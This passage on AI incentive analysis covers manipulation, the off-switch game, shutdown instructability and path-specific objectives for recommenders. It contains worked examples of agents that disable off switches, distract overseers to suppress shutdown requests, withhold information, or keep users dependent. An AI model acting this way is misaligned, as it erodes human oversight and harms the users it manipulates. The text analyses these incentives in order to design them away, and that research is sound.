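| Reliance | Input: a user who never checks answers needs safer ones | Both: users who already depend on the assistant need less persuading, and others may come to depend on it |
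| Instruction | Input: it determines what counts as solving the task | Both: the assistant must answer today's request, and a later request to cancel would end the subscription |

These entries describe what a plausible diagram admits, and a particular product might not have all of the incentives. They also depend on small details of the reward. If developers counted every task solved in a month, a more reliant user would bring more tasks to count, and reliance would become a target under that reward too. If the user could revise the task halfway through, the assistant might gain by steering them towards an easier one. (An instruction that the assistant both obeys and influences needs a diagram with more than one decision.)

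Changing the reward adds reliance and instruction to the targets. Skill is a target in both columns, but the assistant may gain by raising it under one reward and lowering it under the other. Suppose the user lacks a skill, and the assistant can either explain the method, which teaches the skill, or supply a finished answer, which does not.

- Under the reward for solved tasks, a finished answer succeeds 70 percent of the time. An explanation succeeds 90 percent of the time, but would succeed only 60 percent of the time if the user learned nothing from it. The assistant should explain, and 0.3 of its expected reward depends on the user's skill improving.
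- Under the reward for subscriptions, users who have learned the skill renew 50 percent of the time and others 80 percent, whichever reply they received. The assistant should supply the finished answer, and 0.3 of its expected reward depends on the user's skill staying low.

Both assistants have equally large control incentives on skill, but one gains by teaching the user and the other by keeping the user dependent. The incentives could have the same sign with a different product, such as a language course that users pay for because they can see themselves improving.

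### Exploiting a state without changing it

An agent can wrong someone by treating their state purely as an input, not only by manipulating it as a target. The label "input" therefore doesn't show that the agent respects people.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. The exploiter need not have caused the vulnerability or made it worse. The entry recounts a case from John Locke's *Venditio* in which a ship's captain in distress needs an anchor, which usually sells for about 100 pounds. Locke thought it unjust to charge the captain 5,000 simply because he would have to pay it.

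Suppose one captain in 100 is in distress and would pay 5,000 pounds, while the rest would pay only 100. Ignoring the cost of the anchors, a seller who cannot tell them apart should charge everyone 100, since charging everyone 5,000 would bring in an average of only 50 pounds per captain. A seller who can tell them apart averages 149 pounds. Knowing who is in distress is therefore worth 49 pounds per captain, and there is a response incentive on distress. The price has no effect on whether a ship is in trouble, so there is no control incentive, and distress is only an input.

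A check for harm would also miss this case, because a captain whose ship is worth far more than 5,000 pounds is better off with the anchor than without it. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes harmful exploitation from exploitation that benefits both sides, and reports that most philosophers attribute the wrong in the second kind to unfairness.

Locke accepted some prices that respond to need. He also imagined two ships carrying corn, one to Dunkirk, which was close to famine, and the other to Ostend, where conditions were normal. The merchant could justly charge more in Dunkirk, as long as buyers could afford it, because that was the market price there. Locke argued that if the merchant charged less, speculators would buy the corn and resell it at the higher price. He added that merchants would soon stop trading if they could not earn more in good markets to cover their losses in bad ones.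 Both of Locke's cases involve a response incentive on buyers' need, but he condemned only the price that followed one buyer's particular distress. A modeller could represent part of this distinction with separate nodes for local demand and individual distress, but would still have to decide which of them may affect the price.

Philosophers also disagree about when using a vulnerability is wrong. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argues that exploitation is not unjust by definition, although people usually think it shameful to exploit others and degrading to be exploited. The encyclopedia entry points out that nobody blames a chess player for using a weakness in an opponent's defence. Mikhail Valdman's narrower account, which *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014) examines, defines wrongful exploitation as extracting excessive benefits from someone who cannot reasonably refuse the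 offer. The captain cannot refuse, and the price is fifty times the usual one. Valdman's conditions might also fit an assistant that charged users more once they could no longer work without it.

The test for response incentives does not show how excessive a benefit is or whether the person could refuse. It would find a response incentive in Locke's seller, but also in a harbour charity that gave free anchors to distressed captains and charged everyone else. Telling the two apart requires looking at the direction of the response and who gains from it.

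Unfair discrimination is another way to wrong someone without changing them. The university's grade predictor, for example, responds to applicants' race but cannot affect it.

### Changing a person legitimately

It is also a mistake to assume that treating a human state as a target is always wrong, because some people's work is to change others. In Carey and colleagues' example, a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online has control incentives on the students' attendance and test results. Few people would object to a lecturer who tried to improve either. A therapist whose goal is a patient's recovery likewise has a control incentive on the patient's mood.

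If giving people reasons were the only acceptable way to change them, it would be wrong for a therapist to use breathing exercises to end a panic attack. If manipulation covers all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate influence apart from whatever coercion one allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls this a radical conclusion that few would accept.

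The same entry lists ways a man named Irving might get his friend Tonya to do what he wants. He could induce an emotion that makes his preferred option seem more appropriate than it is, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. These tactics target mood and reliance, two of the states in the assistant table. A therapist who calms a patient and a teacher who corrects an overconfident student may change the same states. They differ from Irving because the patient's new mood suits the situation better than the old one did, and the student's self-trust moves closer to the student's ability.

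A node labelled "mood" or "reliance" does not record this difference, but a modeller can add one that does, such as a node measuring the gap between how well users think they could do a task alone and how well they actually could. A control incentive on this gap, together with a calculation showing that the agent gains when the gap widens, would be much closer to evidence of manipulation than a control incentive on reliance. The modeller would need to measure users' real ability, which is harder than counting how often they ask for help.

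Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes influence manipulative, and most of them depend on facts that the control test does not use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum the influential view that manipulation is hidden influence, which its target is not aware of and could not easily notice. The entry offers nagging and guilt trips as counterexamples, because they are hard to miss and still count as manipulation. An agent can have a control incentive whether its influence is hidden or open.

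On Robert Noggle's account, which Werner (2024) discusses in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, whether an act manipulates someone depends instead on how the influencer means to shape that person's attitudes. On this kind of view, a teacher who sincerely passes on a mistake is probably not manipulating anyone. It is less clear how to apply this to a recommender. The intent tests in the previous section can show that changing a user's mood was a reason for choosing certain posts, but not whether the recommender had any standard for what the user ought to feel.

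Persuading people with true reasons can still be disputed. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) considers someone who argues for a true, well-supported claim but leaves out an accurate piece of evidence that seems to count against it, for fear that it would mislead the listener. An assistant that wants a beginner to finish a task might do the same by not mentioning a rare exception to a rule. The user's belief is a target, and the assistant says nothing false. The omission may well help, but the user cannot weigh evidence the assistant has left out.

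Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, make a broader argument for deliberate influence. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose it if they hear that 90 percent survive than if they hear that 10 percent die. They argue that since either description will influence the patient, deliberately picking one is not manipulative. The developer of a recommender could similarly argue that all posts affect moods, so there is nothing wrong with choosing posts for their effect.

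The encyclopedia entry answers with the case of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he cannot help bumping into people. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door as it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable does not excuse this bump. In incentive analysis, the accidental bumps are side effects because they do not serve Jones's goal. The deliberate bump improves his chances by making his rival late, so he has a control incentive on the rival's arrival. The test would also find a control incentive if a passenger pushed a stranger clear of the closing door to keep him from getting hurt.

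## When an agent obeys an instruction and also influences whether it is given

A response incentive on race is a fault in a grade predictor, but people want an AI system to respond when they tell it to switch off. That instruction is a human state that the system may also be able to influence, for instance by keeping its overseer busy. An instruction can have both a response incentive and a control incentive when there are two decisions, though no variable can have both when there is only one.

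### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human wants. The robot is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which yields a utility of 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it act or switch it off.

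Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. Acting at once earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting earns 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot should wait, and the difference of 4 is the value of the human's information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot dealing with a fully rational human never loses by waiting, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this result to the theorem that the value of information is never negative.

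The robot gains by waiting because the human's choice depends on what the action is worth. In the example, the human stops the robot 40 percent of the time. If lightning tripped the switch equally often, waiting would earn only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

People also make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting earns

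0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. The robot's best guess is to act, which is wrong 40 percent of the time, so it defers as long as the human errs less often than that. A robot that was 90 percent sure the action was good would defer only to a human who erred less than 10 percent of the time. If the robot was certain, any chance of human error would give it a reason to disable the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

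Sometimes deferring would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also derive a formula for the gain from waiting over the robot's next best option, when its belief about the action's worth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

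Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its worth, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when the human's choices track the action's worth more closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

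Suppose the robot hears the human's answer and can then take any action. It obeys when e is below 0.4, ignores the answer when e is between 0.4 and 0.6, and does the opposite of what the human says when e is above 0.6. There is then a response incentive on the instruction, even though the robot does not always obey it.

### Objections to the game

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the robot in the game already tries to maximise the human's utility, and that building such a robot is an unsolved problem. A recommender that earns utility from clicks would treat an instruction to switch off as a loss of clicks, not as information about what it should do. The game therefore shows that a robot trying to maximise the human's utility can have a reason to defer, but not how to give a robot that aim.

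A robot with the right aim may still start from wrong beliefs, a problem Carey raised in 2018. Suppose it thinks the action is good with probability 0.95, when the true figure is 0.6, and the human errs 10 percent of the time. The overconfident robot estimates that acting earns 9 and waiting for the human earns 8.5, so it acts without waiting. In fact acting earns 2, and waiting would have earned 5 because the human could have corrected the robot.

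Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately rather than maximize it, because a robot that has too little information about what people want cannot identify which actions are worth proposing. In their simulations, the loss from excess uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The paper also acknowledges that the human is the robot's only source of information in its game. Suppose the robot can run its own test, which is right 90 percent of the time, while the human is right 80 percent of the time and the two err independently. If the test indicates that the action is good and the human says stop, the action is still good with probability 0.77. If the test indicates that the action is bad and the human says go, the probability that it is good is 0.4. The robot should follow its test either way, so once it has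 the test, the human's answer has no value and there is no response incentive on it.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why an AI system might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. The first reason matters because the argument for waiting assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and agents with other attitudes to risk may turn down free information.

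The human may also lack information that the AI system has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. The two versions are equally likely to be running, and the code is equally likely to suit either one.

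| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and they earn an average of 1. That average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. So the assistant sometimes bypasses the user, even though both want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational.

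If the assistant told the user which code it has, the user could make every decision and the pair would earn 2. Garber and colleagues confirm that the human can safely decide alone if the assistant can pass on everything it observes. But they also find cases where limited communication, or giving the human more information, makes the assistant defer less. Their results assume that asking does not reduce the payoff. In the original example, a robot would stop asking a perfectly informed human if each question reduced the payoff by more than 4.

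### An earlier decision

The off-switch game leaves out what the robot might do before the human decides. Suppose an agent earns 10 if it runs to the end and 0 if it shuts down. It loses 20 if it continues after an instruction to stop, which would leave it with −10, so it obeys. The human gives the instruction with probability 0.5, but the agent can distract the human beforehand, which lowers the probability to 0.1 and reduces its payoff by 1.

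The agent earns an average of 0.5 × 10 = 5 if it leaves the human alone and 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 if it distracts the human. It therefore distracts the human and then obeys any instruction that still arrives. The instruction is a target when the agent decides whether to distract the human and an input when it later decides what to do.

We can measure the control incentive by keeping the distraction but having the human give the instruction as often as an undistracted human would. The agent would then earn 5 − 1 = 4 instead of 8, so half of its expected utility depends on suppressing the instruction.

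Raising the penalty for defiance does not help. The next table gives the agent's best results for several penalties.

| Penalty for defiance | Does the agent obey? | Without distraction | With distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | No | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 20 | Yes | 5 | 8 |
| 200 | Yes | 5 | 8 |

With no penalty, the agent ignores the instruction and has no reason to prevent it. At a penalty of 5, the agent still disobeys, but it gains 1 by distracting the human because it then incurs the penalty less often. Once the penalty is high enough to make the agent obey, it gains 3 from distraction, and raising the penalty further doesn't change this. A developer who tested only whether the agent obeyed would conclude that the penalty of 20 had worked completely.

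An agent that preferred to be shut down would have the opposite incentive, to provoke the shutdown instruction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) allows for both incentives by giving a robot one action that blocks its own shutdown and another that causes it.

### Incentives at each decision

Everitt and colleagues point out drawbacks to both ways of applying the single-decision tests to a longer interaction. Treating the whole strategy as one decision hides which decision an incentive belongs to, so the instruction would count only as a target, although the agent obeys it. Testing each decision with the others fixed separates the instruction's roles as input and target, but most of the tests involve a hypothetical change to the problem, such as an added observation, and the agent might then revise its other decisions too. Response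 incentives avoid this difficulty because their definition holds the policy fixed.

When one tests each decision separately, the result can depend on how the agent makes the others. Suppose a lock opens only if an agent enters 9 and then 9 again. If it enters 9 first, it has a control incentive on the second digit. If it enters 8 first, the lock will stay shut whatever comes next, so there is no such incentive. An incentive at one decision may therefore be present

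- under every policy for the other decisions,
- under every optimal policy,
- under at least one optimal policy, or
- under at least one policy of any kind.

Each condition implies the ones below it. In the distraction example, the later decision has a response incentive on the instruction under every policy, because the agent does best to obey whether or not it has distracted the human. The earlier decision has a control incentive under every optimal policy, but not every policy. If the agent were going to shut down whatever the instruction, the instruction would not affect its utility, and it would have no reason to distract the human.

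The graphical tests can still rule incentives out. We can test one decision by treating all the others as chance events and applying the single-decision rule. If this test shows no response or control incentive on a variable, none of the four versions exists at that decision. Here the instruction comes between the two decisions, which rules out a response incentive at the first and a control incentive at the second. A control incentive at the first and a response incentive at the second are still possible, and both exist with the numbers in this example.

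### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out conditions for an AI system that both obeys shutdown requests and leaves people able to make them. In their model, the system makes a decision, the human either requests shutdown or doesn't, the system makes a second decision, and then it either shuts down or keeps running. The second decision is separate from shutdown because the system may no longer be able to shut down, for instance if it has created other programs that carry on its work. The utility is the human's, and 0 is a neutral level.

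Their first condition is obedience:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

S = 0 means that the system and any programs it has created have shut down, and do(H = 0) means that an outside intervention sets the human's request to "shut down". The condition therefore covers requests that the human would never make without that intervention.

The distracting agent is obedient, but it can still harm the human. Suppose the human gains 1 from letting it run in half of all cases and loses 2 in the other half. An undistracted human requests shutdown in exactly the bad cases and so gains 0.5 on average. If distraction prevents four out of five of these requests, the agent also runs in bad cases that make up 40 percent of the total, and the human's average falls to 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.3.

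The second condition, vigilance, rules out the distracting agent because it requires the system to act so that the human stays vigilant. A human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they would expect to be better off with the system shut down than running. They may also request it more often than necessary.

A system could meet both conditions and still do harm by making itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over an electricity network and runs it badly, which leaves the human with a utility of −10, while shutting it down would cause a blackout and reduce that utility to −50. A vigilant human would let it run. The third condition, caution, requires that the human's average utility would be at least 0 if the system shut down.

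Carey and Everitt call a policy that meets all three conditions shutdown instructable, and prove that it leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever the human would expect to do better with the system shut down, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, letting the system run is at least as good as shutting it down. The human's expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that the expected utility of always shutting down is at least 0.

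A system might also benefit people without following their instructions. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot whose users are equally likely to gain or lose 1 by continuing to talk to it. Users normally ask it to stop only if they would lose, but the chatbot can manipulate them into asking for the opposite of what they want. If it does this and then disobeys them, it ends only the conversations in which users would lose, and they gain 0.5 on average, the same as with an honest, obedient chatbot.

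The two chatbots differ if the users' values change. If users come to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot leaves them at −1, whereas shutdown would leave them at 0. Carey and Everitt call a policy non-obstructive if, after such changes, people would still do at least as well under it as under shutdown. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and keeps the human vigilant. People therefore have a reason to want obedience even from a system that already seems to know what they want.

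Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance does not seem to stop a system from avoiding shutdown by withholding information, although they write that a cautious system that ensures vigilance cannot do this. The definition depends on what the human can observe. In the off-switch example, if the robot hid all signs of whether its action was good, the human would know only that the action was worth 2 on average. A vigilant human could then let the robot act every time. All three conditions would hold and the human would get 2, but an informed human would have got 6.

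The conditions also allow manipulation unrelated to shutdown. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, provided those people were better off overall. They also note that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. Developers who could specify that utility exactly could train the system to maximise it, and would have much less need for an off switch.

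### Instructions as evidence of what people want

Some researchers argue that capable agents will tend to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines several of these arguments, including a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent's preferences and choices, including that it does not mind having tampered with the button. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed, it will prevent anyone from pressing it. The agent that distracts its overseer behaves in much the same way.

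Thorstad replies that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when he asks. A request to stop can change an agent's preferences in the same way, because it is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and because an agent that cares about people's preferences may object to defying them.

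To see how strong this evidence can be, suppose an agent shares people's goals and believes that continuing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1,000 and is otherwise worth 10. Its expected utility from continuing is about 9. People request shutdown 90 percent of the time when a catastrophe is coming and 5 percent of the time otherwise. After a request, the chance of catastrophe rises to 1.8 percent and the expected utility of continuing falls to about −7.9. The agent should shut down, even though more than 98 percent of requests are false alarms.

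This reasoning works best when the stakes are high. If the worst outcome were −50 instead of −1,000, continuing would still be worth about 8.9 after the request, so the agent would continue unless it also valued obedience for its own sake. This fits Thorstad's aim, which is to question whether agents about to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down. He argues that anyone who expects such agents to resist must assume that they will badly misunderstand human preferences or care little about them, and must defend that assumption.

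The agent in the distraction example is designed to earn 10 for running regardless of what people want. It also acts before the human has said anything, so it has no request to learn from. An agent that shared the human's goals but was unsure how to achieve them would have a different reason not to distract the human. In the off-switch example, a distraction that prevented four out of five stop instructions would lower the value of waiting from 6 to 2.8. The agent in this example also has a control incentive on the instruction, but it gains by keeping the human attentive.

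Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even an agent that shares people's goals will count any chance of being overruled as a drawback if it regards its goal as settled and expects no useful correction from people. A goal of promoting human welfare would stop it from killing its overseers, but not necessarily from distracting them or making them dependent on it. If the goal adds up welfare across a population, any harm to the few people who hold the off switch will count for little.

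## Changing the objective so that a human state stays an input

A developer may want a recommender that adapts to people's moods without trying to change them. It should still respond to the earlier mood, H0, but no longer gain by changing the later one, H1. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) traces the control incentive to two influences in the diagram: the posts affect H1, and H1 affects the objective. Removing either influence removes the incentive.

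Hiding users' earlier mood from the agent stops it from responding to that mood, but leaves the value of information and the control incentive in place. In the running example, it also raises the share of users who end up agitated from 40 percent to 76 percent.

The developer could stop the posts from affecting moods by banning provocative ones. But agitated users would then give 2 clicks each instead of 6, which would lower the average from 5.4 clicks to 3.8 even if the recommender could see moods. A ban is also hard to extend to other products, since almost anything a recommender shows may affect people.

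The remaining option is to change the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest replacing actual clicks with the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the recommender's reward, but choosing posts that fit the user's original preferences still does.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. A path-specific objective gives the agent no credit for effects that run through a chosen variable. The method is meant for states they call delicate, where it is hard to specify what the state should be and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designer can stop rewarding the agent for changing those beliefs without having to decide which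 beliefs are desirable.

For the recommender, the method has five steps.

1. Mark the later mood, H1, as delicate.
2. Choose a default action, here neutral posts.
3. Work out what mood each user would be in after the default. Neutral posts leave moods unchanged, so this is the earlier mood.
4. Score each kind of post by the clicks it would get from a user in that mood.
5. Train the recommender to maximise this score.

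The score for posts d is U(d, H1(neutral)), where H1(neutral) is the mood that neutral posts would have produced. The test for control incentives uses the same kind of nested counterfactual, but here it serves as the reward.

If the recommender cannot see moods, neutral posts now score higher, by 3.8 to 3.0, the same figures as in the test for control incentives. If it can see moods, its best policy still scores 5.4. The value of information for the earlier mood is therefore 5.4 − 3.8 = 1.6, up from 0.6, because the recommender can no longer compensate for not seeing moods by agitating people. The recommender still has a response incentive on the earlier mood when it observes that mood. It no longer has a control incentive on the later mood, because no path leads from the posts through that mood to the new score.

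| Reward | Sees earlier mood? | Best policy | Actual clicks | Users agitated afterwards | Control incentive on later mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | No | Provoke everyone | 4.8 | 76% | Yes |
| Actual clicks | Yes | Provoke agitated users only | 5.4 | 40% | Yes, for calm users |
| Path-specific | No | Neutral posts for everyone | 3.8 | 40% | No |
| Path-specific | Yes | Provoke agitated users only | 5.4 | 40% | No |

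The redesign reduces clicks by 1 per user if the recommender cannot observe moods, but does not reduce them if it can. A recommender that can observe moods behaves just as it did before, except that its behaviour no longer depends on how easily its posts agitate people. If provocative posts agitated 90 percent of calm users, the original recommender would give everyone provocative posts, as shown earlier, but the redesigned one would still give calm users neutral posts and get 0.3 fewer clicks per user.

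Farquhar and colleagues show the same combination of response without control in a small test environment. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores each route as if the person stayed on the path, so it takes the long one. When the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route. The person's position still affected what it did, although it had no reason to change that position. (Whether anyone wants an agent that walks on past a person in a river is another matter.)

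### Choosing the default

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the protected state. A policy baseline simulates how the state would develop if the agent followed a trusted policy. A state baseline applies a rule for how the state usually develops, and a fixed state stays at its current value. In all three, the value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the control incentive comes back.

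In the running example, all three give the same mood because neutral posts change nothing, but they can differ if moods change by themselves. Suppose three quarters of agitated users calm down when they see neutral posts, while provocative posts keep all of them agitated. With the mood fixed at its current value, provocative posts score 6 for an agitated user and neutral posts score 2. The recommender therefore shows provocative posts and keeps people agitated who would otherwise have calmed down. With neutral posts as the policy baseline, neutral posts score 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.25 and provocative posts score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.25, so the recommender shows neutral posts and most of these users calm down.

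A bad default can defeat the purpose of the redesign. If provocative posts were the default, the score would be calculated as if 76 percent of users were agitated, whatever the recommender showed them. Neutral posts would score 2.72 and provocative posts 4.8. The recommender would again show everyone provocative posts, even though it would have no control incentive on mood.

### Estimating clicks that nobody gave

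The new score depends on clicks that no one can record. Suppose a calm user sees provocative posts, becomes agitated and clicks 6 times. The developer needs to know how many times this user would have clicked on the same posts while calm, which the running example assumes is 1. In practice, the developer would have to estimate that number from users who saw provocative posts and stayed calm, and those users may differ in other ways from the ones who became agitated.

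For example, susceptible users might give provocative posts 4 clicks if they somehow stayed calm. Provocative posts would then score

0.36 × 4 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.08,

which is more than the 3.8 for neutral posts. Ordinary click records would look the same either way, because susceptible users who see provocative posts never do stay calm. To find out, the developer would need an experiment that kept them calm by other means.

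In longer interactions, even experiments may not be enough if one variable lies both on a path that should count and on a path that should not. For example, provocative posts might keep people on the app for longer, and the extra time might add clicks directly but also agitate users. To separate the two effects, one part of the calculation needs the time a user spends after provocative posts, and the other needs the time the same user would have spent after neutral posts, but we can't observe both for the same user. Farquhar and colleagues note that one can compute such effects in a simulation, or estimate them with further assumptions about how the counterfactual cases are related.

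A developer could use a click model to predict the missing clicks, but Everitt and colleagues warn that the prediction must describe the original user, unaffected by any posts read since. Predictions learned from past users' clicks include the effect of agitation, so using them would again reward the agent for changing moods.

Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. This should remove the effect of earlier posts on later clicks. It would not help if a single post were enough to agitate someone.

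### Proxies and side effects

Protecting one variable still lets the agent raise its score through a proxy, such as the bedtimes in the earlier example. Suppose provocative posts also keep susceptible users up late, whatever their mood, and that each of them clicks 2 more times as a result. If the developer protects only mood, provocative posts score 3.0 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2, compared with 3.8 for neutral posts. A recommender that cannot see moods will again show everyone provocative posts, although users' agitation adds nothing to its score.

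Protecting bedtimes too would make neutral posts the better choice. But the developer has to know that bedtimes matter, and each protected variable removes some reward for effects that may be harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision. In their recommender simulation, they protect users' preferences but let the system build loyalty through good service.

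A protected state can also change as a side effect. In an earlier example, provocative posts got more clicks than neutral ones whatever the user's mood, and agitation lowered total clicks. With moods held at their default, provocative posts score 5.2 and neutral posts 2.2, so the redesigned recommender still chooses provocative posts and 76 percent of users still end up agitated. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) criticised the redesigned recommender on these grounds in *Counterfactual control incentives*. An agent may systematically influence a state that is statistically related to its utility, even if it has no incentive to do so.

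Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the protected state to be stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might qualify, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. That seems optimistic for a recommender that fills much of someone's day. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could fail if the content that most interests a user also happens to radicalise them.

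The simulation comes from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike and uses an unstable state. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and users become more interested in the topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time. Preferences still drifted, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people topics they already like. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

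### Estimating and penalising shifts in preferences

Developers can also try to forecast such drift before they deploy a system, and penalise it during training. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to infer a user's current preferences from records of what users saw and chose. They then use an assumed rule for how people choose to predict the user's next choice from these preferences, and can check the prediction against the records. They feed simulated choices back into the network to forecast how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

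They judge a forecast by comparing it with "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur if the recommendations were random, which they use as a stand-in for having no recommender. The penalised recommender maximises the equally weighted sum of the chosen items' value under three sets of preferences: the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations.

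Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe real users' true preferences. The training and validation data contained 10,000 histories of 10 steps each. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which gave a recommender an incentive to push other users towards those preferences. The table shows the results by the users' true preferences, and the totals differ slightly because of rounding.

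| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty, trained on the learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

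The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty scored best when judged by the preferences it had produced, but its users' choices were worth almost nothing when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty reversed this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30 percent, which a company that depends on engagement would notice.

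The last row suggests that developers could train a penalised recommender without experimenting on people. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It gave the unpenalised recommender that planned ahead a total of 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but still ranked it below the penalised one. Carroll and colleagues expect real users to change in more complicated ways than their simulated users, and the method needs a reasonable rule for how people choose.

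A mixed objective weakens a control incentive without removing it, because part of the agent's reward still depends on the user's current state. In the running example, suppose a recommender that cannot see moods gets equal credit for actual clicks and for the clicks users would have given in their earlier mood. Provocative posts score (4.8 + 3.0) / 2 = 3.9, slightly more than the 3.8 for neutral posts, so the recommender still shows everyone provocative posts. Its choice changes only if the hypothetical clicks get more than about 56 percent of the weight. If they got two thirds, the combined weight that Carroll and colleagues give their two safe baselines, provocative posts would score 3.6, less than neutral posts.

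### Which preferences should count

Judging a system by people's initial preferences can keep them from changing their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. A system scored by Bob's preferences at each moment loses 100 the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that. Over more than two steps, its best policy is to convert him. A system scored by his initial preferences leaves him alone if he starts out uninterested. But if he starts out as a believer, it keeps him one, and draws him back if he loses interest. Retraining it on his latest preferences may not help, because as a believer Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

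Another option is to score the system by the preferences a person would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues place both path-specific objectives and their own earlier method in this category. In their example of how this approach can still go wrong, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. Without intervention, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. A system scored by those preferences encourages him to become a poet, and he ends up unhappy. Its score does not depend on his coming to dislike poetry, so this change seems to be a side effect that removing a control incentive would not prevent.

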